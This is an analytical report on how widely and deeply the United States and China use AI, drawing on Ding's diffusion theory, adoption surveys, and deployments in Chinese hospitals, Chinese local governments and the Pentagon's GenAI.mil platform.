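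Gradient Flow's *The Real AI Race* reports that many Chinese hospitals installed DeepSeek's open-weight models within weeks of their release in January 2025, for jobs ranging from sorting pathology slides to writing discharge summaries. Suppose one such hospital still keeps its patient notes on paper. Staff would have to type in the admission notes, test results and prescriptions before the model could write a discharge summary, which would take longer than writing the summary by hand. A survey would probably still count the hospital as an adopter, because a few doctors put general questions to the model. More chips or a better model would hardly help, because the hospital lacks digital records. Companies that do have digital records can have a milder version of this problem. In *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, sinocities names data integration as a challenge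 for Chinese firms that run open models on their own systems.

Many people can also adopt a technology without using it much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, note in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

### Ding's theory and its rival

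According to the established account of how technology shifts power, countries gain power by dominating the newest industries. Wellisz (2024), in a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, calls this the leading-sectors theory and says historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised it. On this view, a country that pioneers a fast-growing industry has a near-monopoly for a while, and the profits make it more powerful than its rivals.

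The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that power has historically shifted through general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, rather than through leading sectors. These technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and work in combination with other inventions. Their benefits come from modest gains in a great many places and arrive slowly, because each industry has to adapt the technology to its own work. That adaptation takes large numbers of competent engineers, so Ding gives most weight to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that spread engineering knowledge widely. He would have a government train many ordinary engineers, whereas one that believed in leading sectors would guard its best inventions and train a few brilliant specialists.

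According to Ding, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries usually credited with making the United States the leading economy. Germany had the top chemists, but American companies applied basic chemical processes across more industries.

Japan's challenge to the United States in the 1980s is a useful test because the two theories predict different outcomes. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors, so the older theory implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it didn't. According to the summary of the book in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply, computers spread faster and further through the American economy than through Japan's. Japan's service industries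 in particular changed too little to raise national productivity. American universities had also trained a broader base of people who could apply computers, and the productivity boom of the 1990s followed.

One of the reviewers, David Kang, thinks Japan was unlikely to catch up with the United States, whatever it did with computers. Japan had about half as many people, so it would have needed about twice the American income per person to match total American income. China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American income per person. Kang also blames Japan's reluctance to reform. Its economy grew by about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, and at 3% it would have reached about $11 trillion by 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion.

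Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also costs a state a lot in welfare and domestic security. By that measure, Japan came closer to the United States than China has. In the early 1990s, Japan's total output reached 71% of America's and its output per person about 85%. China's total output is now around 65% of America's, and its output per person is much further behind. This answers the objection that Japan was no real challenger, but it leaves open whether something other than computers held Japan back. Ding's statistical test covers many more countries, but it examines the link between software skills and the spread of computers, so it doesn't show that wider use of computers makes a country more powerful.

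In the same roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen argue that the theory can't be proved wrong if analysts identify good training systems by looking at where technology spread. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify which institutions work, because those that have worked range from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees. The theory is therefore better at explaining past contests than at predicting who will win the next one.

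The theory is also narrower than the book's title suggests. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. For example, the theory doesn't cover what a country would gain by using a large inference fleet to break into its rival's networks.

### China's diffusion deficit

A country has a diffusion deficit when it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that common assessments of China's rise give too much weight to invention, and he illustrates the mistake with the Soviet Union. His shorter version of the argument, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), notes that by 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national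 product on research than the United States did, and that American officials worried it was producing about twice as many science PhDs. But a 1969 CIA assessment found no major branch of industry in which the average Soviet technology in use matched that of the United States or Western Europe. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

Ding sees a similar gap in China. The country ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Chinese businesses had also been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. For AI, he counted the universities able to train an average AI engineer, which he defined as those employing at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 such universities and China had 29. In *China's AI Implementation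 Gap*, Ding also cites regulatory obstacles.

The university count suits the theory because it measures how widely expertise is spread rather than how good the best departments are. But it describes China before ChatGPT, and a single conference paper is weak evidence of how well a university teaches. The information technology index mostly measures access and adoption, two of the four meanings above, and reveals little about whether firms have reorganised their work. Ding treats mobile payments and high-speed rail as exceptions to the pattern, so a general ranking can miss a technology that China spreads quickly. Sources disagree about whether AI is another exception. The Wire China (2026) reports that adoption in China is still significantly lower than in the United States, while executives quoted in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) think China is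 ahead in getting AI to ordinary users. According to Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, the Chinese government's national plan to speed up adoption sets ambitious goals.

### Why the gains come late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms benefit from a general-purpose technology only after they have invested in new procedures, training and software, and national accounts record much of that investment as a cost but not what it creates.

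For example, suppose an insurance company has 100 employees who process 100,000 claims a year.

- In the first year, ten of them stop processing claims and redesign the work around AI. The company handles 90,000 claims with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10%.
- Two years later, all 100 are back at work under the new procedures and handle 130,000 claims. Measured productivity is now 30% above where it started.

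Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. The dip is misleading because the ten employees were building something valuable. The later rise exaggerates progress because part of it is the return on their earlier work. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted American data for such investments related to computer hardware and software, they found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

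This means that, of two countries under a cap, the one reorganising faster could look less productive for several years. But a technology that has little effect would also produce disappointing figures, and the two cases are hard to tell apart in the early years.

Electricity had a long delay of this kind. In an interview excerpted by the blog climateerinvest (*China vs. USA*, 2026), Ding says that American productivity rose only four decades after the first dynamo. Other inventions, such as the steam turbine, had to come first. Narayanan and Kapoor note that factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged the whole building around the flow of production.

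Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI, too, to take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from the slower work of getting people and institutions to change. Where mistakes are dangerous, they think people will have good reason to be cautious, and this will slow adoption. Their example is a program for predicting sepsis, sold by the American medical software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use.

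The essay's case is strongest for hospitals, courts and other places where somebody has to answer for errors. It is weaker for office work, because workers can use a model on the computers they already have, and no factory has to be rebuilt. Models have also become much more capable since the essay came out in April 2025. Better models may remove some of the delay in adoption, but they don't change the rules on who can sign a prescription.

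### Using up what existing models can do

If the economy takes decades to absorb a technology, a cap that froze the best models tomorrow would leave most of their value still to be gained. The two countries would go on competing to digitise records, train staff and redesign jobs around models that both already had. Much of this work wouldn't need the newest model, and open-weight models would let firms in either country take part. Ding's essay on the diffusion deficit cites an estimate that over 90% of productivity improvements in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

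A freeze could even speed up reorganisation. A company that expects a much better model in six months has reason to put off a two-year redesign, since the new model may need a different one. If the model won't change, the company can plan around it now.

A cap would also limit how long a lead in diffusion could last. Suppose, for illustration, that full use of existing models would add 10% to either country's output, and that one country reaches this level steadily over ten years and the other over twenty. The faster country's advantage grows to 5% of output in the tenth year, then shrinks to nothing by the twentieth. The total advantage is about half a year's output (½ × 20 × 5%), which is large but temporary. Without a cap, new models would keep increasing the possible gains, and the slower country might never catch up. Real gains wouldn't follow straight lines, and the leader could invest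 its early profits in a longer-lasting advantage.

How much unused potential AI has under a cap depends on why people aren't using it more. A frozen model could still be much more useful if the obstacle is paper records or untrained staff, but a cap would preserve the obstacle if the model makes too many mistakes. Both obstacles exist today. Current models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and reorganisation wouldn't fully make up for that. Ding's history can't settle how much potential a frozen model has, because the technologies he studied kept improving as they spread, and continual improvement is part of his definition of a general-purpose technology. Nobody has observed such a technology spreading after its makers had to stop improving its core.

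### Agents that install themselves

AI can do some of the work of adapting a workplace to it. For example, an AI agent can already write the software that connects a model to a company's database. Earlier technologies couldn't do any of this work; an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique in this respect, with self-replication becoming the main driver of its spread. Ding doesn't answer this question in his reply to his reviewers.

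The most serious objection to using Ding's theory here is that AI agents might remove the reason he gives for slow diffusion. In his account, diffusion is slow because each workplace needs engineers, who take years to train. If agents could do the engineers' job, a country could add more of them as fast as it could find chips to run them on. A university shortage like the one Ding measured in China would then matter less, and a shortage of chips would matter more. The country with more chips for inference could use them to spread AI through its own economy, so capacity and diffusion would no longer be separate advantages.

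In the hospital with paper records, agents could read scanned notes, put them into a standard format and write the program that passes them to the model, but somebody would still have to scan the paper. The managers would have to let the agents see patient data, decide who checks the summaries and accept responsibility when one is wrong. Agents could prepare these decisions, but they couldn't make them unless the hospital and the law allowed it. The engineering might take weeks instead of years, while the rest took about as long as before.

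The cap somewhat weakens the objection. It would hold agents near the level they had reached when it began, apart from gains from more inference, better tools and permitted training. If agents at that level could adapt an ordinary business with little help, past rates of diffusion would be a poor guide to the years under a cap. If they still needed an engineer's help, the number of engineers would continue to limit how fast AI spread for as long as the cap held.

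## How firms and people in each country use AI

The country that already uses AI more widely would have a head start when the cap began. Microsoft, which uses the same method for the United States and China, finds that Americans are much more likely than Chinese people to use AI, but a Chinese government count suggests a far smaller gap. Both measure how many people use AI. There is less evidence on how much work people and firms do with it, and most of that evidence puts the United States ahead.

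### How many people use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months therefore counts as much as someone who uses it all day. The estimate starts from records of software use on more than a billion Windows devices, as THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains. Microsoft then adjusts for other devices, internet access and population.

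For the first half of 2025, this method gave 26.3% for the United States and 15.4% for China. China still had many more users because it has more people. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, converts the shares into about 58 million Americans and 150 million Chinese. For the second half, *Globalno usvajanje AI 16,3% u 2025. godini, veći jaz sjevera i juga*, a Croatian report by Mreža on Microsoft's data, gives 28.3% and 16.3%, so the American lead had grown by about one percentage point.

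The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which the Chinese government controls, counted more than 600 million people using generative AI in December 2025, up 142% in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed*. That is about 43% of China's population, whereas Microsoft's 16.3% would mean only about 160 million people.

Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low. Microsoft has limited coverage of parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). It also tracks only selected websites and apps, so it misses AI built into other software. That gap probably matters more in China, where people do much of their messaging, shopping and paying inside a few large apps. ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours'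 *China’s AI runs on American chips*. That is more than double the number of users Microsoft's rate implies for all AI products in China, though the ByteDance figure is roughly a year more recent and may count some people twice.

Microsoft probably undercounts Americans too. The survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found about 40% of American adults using generative AI in August 2024, well above Microsoft's 26.3% for the first half of 2025. That 40% is only roughly comparable with CNNIC's 43%, because the Chinese count came 16 months later, when more Americans would also have been using AI. The 43% is also a share of everyone, including children, so the share of Chinese adults could be higher. If CNNIC's count is about right, the shares of people using AI in the two countries are much closer than in Microsoft's figures, and it isn't clear which is higher.

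Neither country leads the world in AI use per person. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft put AI use at 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States, which ranked 21st, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. So training the best models doesn't by itself make a population use them. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that use also varies widely from place to place within the United States.

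Better models can still bring in users. South Korea's share rose from 30.7% to 37.1% between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft attributes part of Asia's recent growth to models that handle Asian languages better. ChatGPT use in South Korea had already surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. A training cap would weaken this source of growth. The United States and China would lose less than many other countries, because both already have models that work well in their main languages.

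### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If that growth of half a percentage point a month continued, half of American firms would use AI in early 2031. Each firm counts equally in these figures, whether it has two people or 50,000, so the share of Americans who work for a firm that uses AI could be much higher. The Census Bureau's 22% is not comparable with CNNIC's 43%, which is a share of people rather than firms.

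The consulting company McKinsey surveyed both regions in March 2025 and found almost no difference, with 56% of respondents in Greater China and 57% in North America using AI. CSIS gives a breakdown:

- In Greater China, 25% used AI regularly for work and 31% for both work and personal purposes.
- In North America, 15% used it regularly for work and 42% for both.

These groups add up to the two totals, so the totals seem to cover everyone who used AI at least partly for work. McKinsey's North American respondents were about twice as likely to use AI as working-age Americans in Microsoft's count for the same half-year, so they probably weren't typical workers, and the Chinese respondents may not have been either. Still, the survey suggests that Chinese professionals took up AI as readily as American ones.

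| Who counted | When | What counts as use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Second half of 2025 | Person aged 15 to 64 used a tracked AI product | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| CNNIC | December 2025 | Person uses generative AI | not counted | over 600 million, about 43% of the population |
| McKinsey | March 2025 | Respondent uses AI, at least partly for work | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
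| Census Bureau | July 2026 | Firm uses AI | 22% of firms | not counted |

Many Chinese companies now press their staff to use AI. Janet Tang of the consultancy AlixPartners told the Los Angeles Times that more of them are setting internal targets for its use. Such targets can raise adoption quickly, but they make adoption figures less informative, because an employee with a quota has a reason to use AI on work that doesn't need it.

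### The targets in AI Plus

The Chinese government also has national targets. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to a Foreign Policy article reposted in Russian by the site Minval Politika. The article notes that it isn't clear what these percentages measure.

How hard China's 70% target is to reach depends on what it counts. If a person counts once they own a phone with an AI assistant, China could reach 70% with hardly any firm changing how it works. If the target means that 70% of firms have handed work over to agents, that share would be more than three times the share of US firms that use any AI.

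The plan doesn't show how much AI China uses now, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who studies China, has pointed to the government's ambitious programmes as evidence that China is far ahead in using AI. Qian objects that many claims about China's AI advantage mistake ambitions for achievements.

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that the Chinese government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to create more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. The second target is more than ten times the first, which suggests that the government expects most of the benefit to come from using AI rather than selling it. But a factory may install AI, new machines and better software in the same year, so it will be hard to tell how much of the added value came from AI.

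### The case that America uses AI more deeply

A November 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, reposted in Russian by Minval Politika, argued that the United States has a decisive lead in using AI and is likely to keep it. Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments reportedly rushed to install DeepSeek's model in early 2025, but according to the article, analysts found within months that adoption was shallow, limited and slow. Many organisations had put the model on standalone machines instead of connecting it to the software their staff used.

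The article attributes the weakness to China's lower level of digitisation:

- American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much, on average, as Chinese ones.
- The American market for enterprise software, such as programs for managing customer relations and analysing sales, is about ten times as large as China's.
- A 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries ranked the United States 17th and placed China in the bottom half.
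- About 95% of American doctors use electronic medical records, while many Chinese clinics, particularly in rural areas, still keep theirs on paper.

These differences matter because AI spreads more easily through systems that firms already have. An American company that keeps its customer records in a cloud program can get an AI assistant when the supplier adds one. According to the article, small businesses in particular prefer standard products that are easy to install and update, and they seldom experiment with open-source tools.

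The size of the software market probably overstates the difference. China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, so relative to output the American market is about 6.5 times as large as China's. Chinese companies may also pay less for similar software or write more of their own. The cloud index is four years old, and a country can digitise a lot in that time. More importantly, all four comparisons describe how ready organisations are to use AI. They make it plausible that American firms use it more deeply, but they don't measure how much work those firms do with it.

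The same article argues that China is slow to move technology from universities into business. China awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2022, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. But between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers with industry partners as Chinese researchers did. The article also updates Ding's count of universities able to train an average AI engineer. In 2023 and 2024, 150 American universities and 38 Chinese ones met his standard, a ratio of about four to one, down from about 5.5 to one three years earlier.

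The Foreign Affairs article also predicts that AI Plus will do some harm. One of the plan's priorities, global cooperation, is vague, and local officials who follow the plan closely might divert money to it from proven uses. The government's preference for state companies and national champions can also keep weak products on the market. Other firms would have little reason to adopt them, so official support wouldn't necessarily spread the use of AI.

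### OpenClaw and the case for China's speed

Those who think China is ahead point to how quickly its people and companies adopt new products. The best-known recent example is OpenClaw, free software for building a personal AI agent that carries out commands on the user's computer. Its Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, first released it as Clawd in November 2025. Use began to grow rapidly in March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*.

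About 50 people waited outside an internet company's headquarters in Beijing for engineers to help them install OpenClaw, the Los Angeles Times reports, and similar crowds formed over several days there and in Shenzhen. One human resources manager hoped to use OpenClaw to find and screen job applicants, and said she was afraid of falling behind. A student used it during an internship at a property agency to make promotional videos and run social media accounts. Tencent then built OpenClaw into WeChat, its app.

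Accounts of what followed differ. Chinese authorities warned several times that the agents could leak data, but the Los Angeles Times reported that interest hadn't faded. The Foreign Affairs article says that security flaws and poor performance soon limited the software's spread. The article was written months later, when there had been more time to see whether people kept using it.

Even if many people gave up on OpenClaw, it pushed companies to develop better products. On 20 May, only about two months after OpenClaw took off, Alibaba released MuleRun, a service that lets agents run code and automate tasks more safely. CFR describes it as Alibaba's polished response to the craze. Its release doesn't mean that businesses have adopted it.

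China's large platforms could also partly make up for the country's weakness in enterprise software. A small shop that takes orders and payments through WeChat might get an AI agent through an app update, without buying its own cloud software. The agent could answer customers and track orders, but it couldn't use a stock list kept on paper.

China's clearest lead is in factories. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to industry figures in The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article. Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony* puts China's installations at nearly nine times the American number. China has about four times the population, so it installs more than twice as many robots per person. But many industrial robots repeat a programmed movement that requires no AI model. AI may still be easier to add later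 in factories full of robots and sensors, because they already have the machines and the data.

Foreign Policy reports that Beijing has treated data as a factor of production since 2020, alongside labour and capital. The government hopes to make industry more efficient by analysing data from factories, logistics networks and cities, in part with small specialised models that are far from the frontier. Choyleva cites a robot tested on a pig farm in Hebei, which uses a camera to find the right spot near a pig's tail and vaccinates without a needle. It succeeded in 93.3% of its injections. A training cap or a large inference fleet would make little difference to machines like this, because each can run a small model on its own chip.

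According to Financial Express, the United States is ahead in using AI in services such as health care and transport. Services make up most of the American economy, and much of that work involves text and records, which language models can handle. China could therefore lead in using AI in factories while the United States leads in services.

### Chinese models abroad

Companies in other countries also use Chinese models. RAND (2026) estimates that Chinese language models' share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% in two months, mostly because of DeepSeek. Traffic to American models' websites kept growing steadily over the same period, so Chinese models probably attracted many people who hadn't used AI much before, as well as some who switched. Chinese models passed 20% of the market in 11 countries and gained most in developing countries and those with close political and economic ties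 to China.

Microsoft (2026) found a similar pattern in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and it was spreading quickly in Africa, helped by partnerships with companies such as Huawei.

Counts of visits to a model's website don't include people who download the model and run it themselves. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, according to The Cipher Brief, and developers have made over 180,000 modified versions of them. However, downloads don't measure use well, because one company may download the same model hundreds of times as it sets up new machines, and another may try it once and delete it.

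The most widely cited figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through a single connection. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese models handled more of OpenRouter's tokens than American models did in a typical week in the spring of 2026. The figures are grouped by the country that made the model, so they don't show that China uses more AI than the United States. When a developer in California uses Qwen, for example, the tokens count as Chinese.

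OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical. A service for switching between models attracts developers who compare prices, and they have the most reason to choose cheap Chinese models. The figures leave out people who use the ChatGPT or Doubao apps, and companies, such as banks, that have direct contracts with OpenAI. They also leave out companies that run downloaded Chinese models on their own chips, and that omission could make the figures understate the use of Chinese models.

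A lead in tokens can also go with a small share of spending. Suppose Chinese models handle 60 of every 100 tokens and charge a tenth of the American price:

- Chinese models earn 60 × 0.1 = 6 units.
- American models earn 40 × 1 = 40 units.
- The Chinese share of spending is 6 ÷ 46, or about 13%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how Chinese models could process more tokens even though, as 80,000 Hours reports, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The daily token totals that Chinese officials publish can also rise without people getting more work done, because reasoning models use more tokens per answer.

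Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* compares the contest to a competition between platforms, in which the number of people who build on a technology matters more than who currently has the best benchmark score. China benefits differently depending on how foreigners use its models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, earns about 70% of its revenue from customers abroad who pay to use its models over the internet, according to The Cipher Brief. When a foreign company downloads Alibaba's Qwen for free, Alibaba receives no money or usage data, but the company's engineers become familiar with Chinese technology and may buy related services later.

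China also has little control over its downloaded models, which Foreign Policy points out have no off switch. The United States could order its companies to stop serving a country, but China couldn't recall a model that the country's firms already run on their own chips. Governments that fear losing access might therefore prefer Chinese models.

China also exports AI inside machines. Choyleva notes that vehicles from WeRide and Pony.ai already carry passengers in Singapore, and that another Chinese company has signed an agreement to put AI robots in Vietnamese shoe factories. Chinese companies earn money from these exports but not from free downloads, and each machine needs only enough computing power for its own job.

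### Who is ahead in breadth, intensity and gains

More people use AI in China than in the United States, even by Microsoft's low count. The share of people who use it is higher in the United States by Microsoft's figures, but about equal in the two countries by CNNIC's. McKinsey's survey, the only one that covers firms in both countries, found no real difference between them in 2025. The United States therefore doesn't have a secure lead in how widely AI is used.

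The United States probably uses AI more intensively than China, at least in office work. American firms have more of the software that makes regular use easy, and companies pay far more for American models, though many of the buyers are outside the United States. The supply of chips also suggests an American lead. In the earlier illustration, the United States had about five times as much inference compute as China, with a quarter of the people. Even if only a third of American inference served domestic users, Americans would still have nearly seven times as much per person. China's cheaper models narrow the gap in tokens, but probably don't close it for demanding work, which uses the most compute.

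Neither country has yet shown large economy-wide gains that clearly come from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The productivity J-curve could explain this, since companies pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it. Or many of the agents may not be worth their cost.

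Software provides the most detailed evidence. Microsoft reports that developers worldwide uploaded code changes to GitHub, which it owns, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier, and created 45% more new projects. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, so most of the extra activity apparently never reached a user.

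Jobs for American software developers grew by 8.5% in 2025, to about 2.2 million. Microsoft suggests that AI made software cheaper to write, so companies ordered more of it, but it says the full effect on employment is not yet known. If the explanation is right, part of the gain from AI is software that companies previously couldn't afford, and measures of output per developer would miss some of that software's value.

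The evidence of gains in China is mostly individual examples, such as the vaccinating robot or the student who paid less than five yuan (about 70 cents) for a working company website. These show that AI can be useful, but not how much it adds to national output. If China gains more than the United States, the difference may appear first in manufacturing, where it will be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary robots.

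## How governments and armed forces use AI

A government can use AI directly to process permits, monitor a city or plan a military operation, without waiting for firms to become more productive and pay more tax. Ding's theory of diffusion doesn't cover military gains, so a country could be slow to spread AI through its economy and still use it well in its armed forces.

Governments can also tell their staff to use AI. In February 2025, the Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou, a provincial capital, urged senior city officials to master models such as DeepSeek's and use them in making decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). In December, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth emailed his department's workforce to announce GenAI.mil, an AI platform for all staff. He called it a giant step toward mass adoption, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok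 Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

States hold data that few firms can get. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's planning agency, suggests using models on police case records, surveillance footage and satellite readings.

### DeepSeek in Chinese public bodies

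DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed it, according to a Chinese think tank cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). Guiyang used it for a chatbot, a non-emergency phone line and an emergency dispatch system that recommends first aid. Beijing's version helps people register companies. District governments used DeepSeek's models for tasks from proofreading to locating lost people, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek drives AI adoption by local Chinese governments from Shenzhen to Kunshan* (2025). To attract AI companies, Xiamen's government listed over 100 possible uses in a document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most were harmless, such as catching errors in forms, but several involved surveillance. These were proposals, so the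 list doesn't measure actual use.

Many public bodies bought "all-in-one machines", servers that come with chips, software and a model already installed. By March 2025, more than 30 Chinese manufacturers were making them with DeepSeek's models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech firms from Huawei to Inspur push ‘all-in-one’ DeepSeek AI servers* (2025). According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, they appealed to the public sector because government departments usually require data to stay on their own premises, on physically isolated hardware, and hospitals want to keep patient records inside the hospital. The machines also save buyers from choosing chips and making the software work on them. Another reason, according to *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* in Ding's ChinAI newsletter, is that Chinese organisations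 are less used to paying for software as a service.

But the same chips could do more work in a shared data centre than in isolated machines. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, so it needs many simultaneous requests to keep its chips busy, and a single office or hospital may rarely have enough. At busy times, an isolated machine can't use another office's spare capacity, and CAICT acknowledges that the machines handle large numbers of simultaneous requests poorly.

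Demand soon weakened. Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site, asked industry insiders about repeat sales and found only one leading vendor that had made any, selling two machines to a research institute. A salesperson said enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten since April 2025. One state-owned company in Guangdong issued a 10,000-word tender for a machine, but the purchase list had six lines and didn't mention the type of chip.

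Ding, who translated the Leiphone report, concludes that state companies and local governments mostly wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek. His theory predicts slow diffusion, so he had reason to find the report convincing. The report also covers only sales of machines, so an agency that used DeepSeek through a cloud service wouldn't appear in it. But *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, from the Chinese research institute 人民中科研究院, describes similar problems. It reports that over 100 government bodies had connected to DeepSeek, some because others had done so, and that some local governments had spent heavily on the model and computing equipment without getting the results they expected.

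China's October 2025 guidelines warn officials against "forced or ineffective usage" and tell county governments, in principle, to use the models and chips of higher-level governments instead of installing their own. If officials comply, China will get more inference from the chips it has. Thome names a lack of computing infrastructure as a bottleneck for government AI in many parts of China. But because many of the country's new data centres stood unused in early 2025, better sharing could help as much as new chips.

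State-owned companies were buying AI before R1 appeared. The consultancy Sinolytics, in *Chinese AI*, counted 931 AI procurement projects by these companies in 2024, up from 92 in 2023. The 551 projects that disclosed a value totalled 3.22 billion yuan, an average of about 5.8 million yuan ($800,000) each. These figures don't measure how much the companies' staff use what was bought.

### What doctors do with it

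Hospitals offer better evidence because researchers have surveyed doctors as well as counted installations. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the public announcements of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals up to June 2025. They found 58 DeepSeek models in 48 hospitals, mainly to help doctors diagnose patients and choose treatments. Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before deployment, and only 13 gave results. They also found 27 published studies of DeepSeek in health care, but none tested a model that one of these hospitals had deployed.

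Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence*, surveyed critical care doctors at leading Chinese hospitals in December 2024 and a second group a year later. Among all doctors surveyed, the share using generative AI rose from 64.7% to 94.1%, and the share using it daily rose from about 14% to 32%. The share with formal training barely changed, from 13.2% to 13.7%.

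The size of the increase is uncertain. Only 25.5% of the second group recalled using AI before January 2025, although 64.7% of the first group had reported using it by then. Either the two groups differed or many doctors misremembered. Zhou and colleagues also recruited volunteers through conferences and WeChat groups, which may have attracted doctors already interested in AI.

The survey also gives reason to doubt that official orders do much to increase doctors' use of AI, even if government pressure can lead hospitals to install DeepSeek. Of the 350 doctors in the second group who used AI, half ranked better Chinese models as the main reason they used it more, and 31% chose easier access. Only two doctors chose their institution's policy or infrastructure.

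### GenAI.mil and other American programmes

In the United States, the best-documented public use of AI is in the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department. The department awarded as much as $800 million to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to build systems for it, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. It launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026 it announced that it would add ChatGPT, but staff waited almost seven months for access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, reported the launch of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 1 September.

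The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly anyway. It passed one million within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*) and reached 1.7 million by the end of June (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By late September, more than two million people, about two-thirds of the three million employees with access, had used it in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

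Some of these users had switched to GenAI.mil from other AI tools. About 700,000 had used NIPRGPT, an earlier Pentagon chatbot, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, and one defence official thought NIPRGPT was more capable than the early GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop reports that five of the six military branches adopted GenAI.mil in place of older systems.

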